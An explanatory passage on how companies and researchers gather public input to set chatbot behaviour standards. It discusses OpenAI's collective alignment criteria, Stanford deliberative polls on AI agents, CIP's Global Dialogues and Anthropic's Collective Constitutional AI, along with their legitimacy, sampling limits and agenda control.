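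The manager who wants to avoid hiring women is one of these cases. On average, participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection, but they also wanted a neutral tone that did not scold the user. Hitzig and colleagues made a shorter version of the dataset with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. Its criteria for this case include a warning about the law and a challenge to the stereotype, but not the moral objection or the neutral tone. The shorter version is easier to use in training, but it leaves out the two criteria on which a developer most needs guidance.

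The researchers then tested whether the criteria predict people's choices. In a second study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people chose the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. No scoring could predict every choice, because the raters disagreed. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75 percent of pairs.

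### Projects in which people talk to each other

OpenAI's study and the Polis project both collected judgments without real discussion. Participants in OpenAI's study did not see the criteria others wrote, and those on Polis saw statements but could not argue about them.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs deliberative polls, a method that James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* reports more than 150 such polls in 50 countries. Participants rate proposals from 0 to 10, read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with people who may disagree, and question a panel of experts. Then they rate the proposals again.

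A control group shows how much opinions would have changed anyway. Suppose participants' average support for letting an AI agent pay bills rises from 4 to 6, while support in a similar group that took no part rises from 4 to 4.5. The process then accounts for 1.5 points of the change.

In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as industry partners. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that they preferred an agent to ask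 them directly rather than guess from their location or language.

These answers include conditions that a vote can't record. An Arena voter can choose an agent that books a flight without asking over one that asks first, but can't add "only if the flight costs less than $100". The lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

The method can also inform legislation. In October 2025, 202 people from across the country and another 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

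#### Global Dialogues and citizens' assemblies

CIP's Global Dialogues are harder to classify. Every two months, CIP questions about 1,000 people from around 70 countries through an online tool that uses AI to translate and moderate. Participants mainly seem to write answers and mark which other participants' answers they agree with. This is closer to Polis than to a Stanford discussion group, although CIP calls it deliberation.

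The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) gives varying figures for its dialogues. Its *Democracy and AI* counts six with over 10,000 participants in 2025, while its *How the World Lives with AI* counts seven rounds with more than 6,000. The results also depend on the question. In one case, 58 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives, while Agnew, CIP's research director, gives 37 percent for a similar question about government representatives. CIP held an eighth dialogue with the Windfall Trust on how to share the wealth that AI creates (*Built on Shared Knowledge*).

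In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people typically meet for several days, hear evidence and write recommendations. Much of the work on assemblies about AI was still preparation in 2026. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring such assemblies into international AI governance, published a white paper in July and was designing a toolkit for local assemblies in September.

| Project | What participants judge | Contact between participants | Result |
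|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | General rules | Votes on each other's statements | Principles used to train a model |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Answers to hard cases | None | Changes to the Model Spec, lists of criteria |
| Global Dialogues | Questions about AI in society | Reactions to written answers | Survey results, tests for models |
| Stanford's forum on AI agents | Proposals for how agents should behave | Small-group discussion, with experts | Ratings before and after |

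### What discussion does to opinions

Stanford's best evidence on chatbots comes from an earlier forum that Meta commissioned. It involved 1,545 people in 166 small groups, with a control group in each country, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) found that participants changed their minds significantly on many questions, and that the views of chatbot users and non-users converged.

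Participants also became more positive about AI. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or the briefing may have made the technology sound better than it is. To separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing, the organisers would need a third group that gets the briefing papers but has no discussion, because the control group gets neither.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers some evidence that deliberation can improve people's opinions as well as change them. It links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. If people were just following the majority in their group, the quality of the arguments should matter less. But the link is a correlation, and people may judge an argument well reasoned because they are inclined to agree with it.

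There seems to be no published test of whether deliberation changes how people later vote on actual chatbot answers. Such a test could show whether discussing flattery for an hour makes people less likely to reward it.

Discussion also takes time, which limits how many questions a public can settle. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. This would allow many more discussions, but people would not hear the arguments themselves, and hearing them is a large part of the reason to deliberate. The agents would also have to represent their users accurately, and CIP is only beginning to test how well models predict different groups' views.

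### The argument from legitimacy

The main argument for deliberative methods is about who has the right to set a standard. People disagree about how a chatbot should discuss religion or politics, so no single standard will satisfy everyone. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people can accept principles they dislike if a fair process produced them.

Open voting does badly on this test. Arena's visitors select themselves, the most active count many times, and someone who wants help with an orchid has not agreed to set a standard for other people. The organisers of *Collective Constitutional AI* selected participants to resemble the public. The participants knew they were choosing rules for a chatbot, and each could vote and propose statements on the same terms.

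This argument would hold even if the public's constitution had produced exactly the same model as Anthropic's, because a user who objected to a rule would still have gotten a better answer when they asked who chose it. But a fair procedure confers little legitimacy if the company can ignore the outcome.

#### Who sets the agenda and decides

So far, the companies have controlled both what people were asked to judge and how the results were used. OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote most of the options with the help of its models, and decided which proposals to accept after people had ranked the options. It also says that changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Spec are less likely to pass. LLMBase concludes that fundamental values remain largely up to the company. In Anthropic's case, the researchers decided which statements were relevant and where to set the cutoff. Anthropic later said it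 had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Organisers can influence the agenda, but Huang and colleagues think their 21 opening statements are unlikely to have affected the result much, since participants soon had hundreds of others to vote on. Stanford had academics and civil-society groups check its briefing papers for balance. One of those groups was CIP, which lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners and Google's charitable arm among its funders, so the checks were not fully independent of the industry.

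On the final decision, OpenAI argues that participants judged single answers without weighing wider risks. Someone can reasonably like a campaign message written for them and still not want a machine to write millions of such messages. That is a good reason not to treat the rankings as binding, but also a reason to explain the wider risks to participants and ask them again.

A published process at least lets outsiders see when a company turns down what the public asked for. OpenAI's participants, for example, wanted more tailored political content, and the company said no. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) likewise lets readers compare the public's principles with the company's. When a company tests several models on Arena and releases one that voters liked less, outsiders usually don't find out.

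A more demanding solution is to take the process away from the companies. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang call for a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and governments. They focus on how fast AI should advance, and argue that evaluators can't reassure rivals if the companies engage them and they apply the companies' own risk thresholds. The same reasoning applies to standards for chatbots. An independent assembly would still need someone to make companies follow its recommendations.

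#### A thousand people

A thousand participants is far fewer than Arena's millions, but a random sample of 1,000 people can measure the split on a yes-or-no question to within about 3 percentage points. In the earlier example, where voting was slightly correlated with opinion, 5 million volunteers gave an estimate only about as accurate as one from 200 random respondents. The deliberative samples are not truly random either, because people have to agree to take part and some projects require English or familiarity with AI.

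Sample size becomes a bigger problem when organisers divide participants into groups. A Global Dialogue with 1,000 people from 70 countries averages 14 people per country. In Anthropic's project, each of the 275 statements can have received only about 139 votes on average, perhaps 49 of them from the smaller opinion group. If 85 percent of each group agrees with a statement, the margin of error on its score is about 0.1 either way. The median score was 0.70, close to the cut-off of 0.723, so chance probably decided whether many statements were included.

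*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly addresses this by requiring support from both opinion groups, but it can't protect a minority too small to form a group. If 5 percent of each group strongly oppose a rule that everyone else supports, the rule still scores about 0.90.

#### What principles leave undecided

Broad principles win wide support partly because they leave difficult choices open, and few people will vote against respect or honesty. The median statement in Anthropic's project had a polarisation index of 0.25, which corresponds, for example, to 85 percent agreeing, 10 percent disagreeing and 5 percent passing. But the public's constitution also includes a principle favouring the friendliest answer, and a chatbot commenting on a mediocre poem may have to choose between being friendly and being honest.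 Huang and colleagues did not rank the principles, so the model had to resolve such conflicts itself.

It is also unclear how closely a model follows its principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether a model trained on a constitution follows each principle in it. *C3AI* also cites earlier work in which specific principles steered the details of a model's behaviour better than general ones.

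Organisers can therefore ask for more specific rules. In a CIP project on political bias, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped to produce 400 test prompts and 107 criteria. Agreement across the political groups on what counts as bias was over 70 percent. OpenAI's criteria are even more specific, since each applies to a single prompt.

But specific rules cover fewer situations and reveal more disagreement, as the hiring case did. A developer has to extend the judgments on 986 prompts to millions of new ones, usually with a language model or reward model. For most everyday requests, such as whether to answer the question about the orchid in three sentences or a page, no public has set a rule, and the developer still decides using its ratings and tests.
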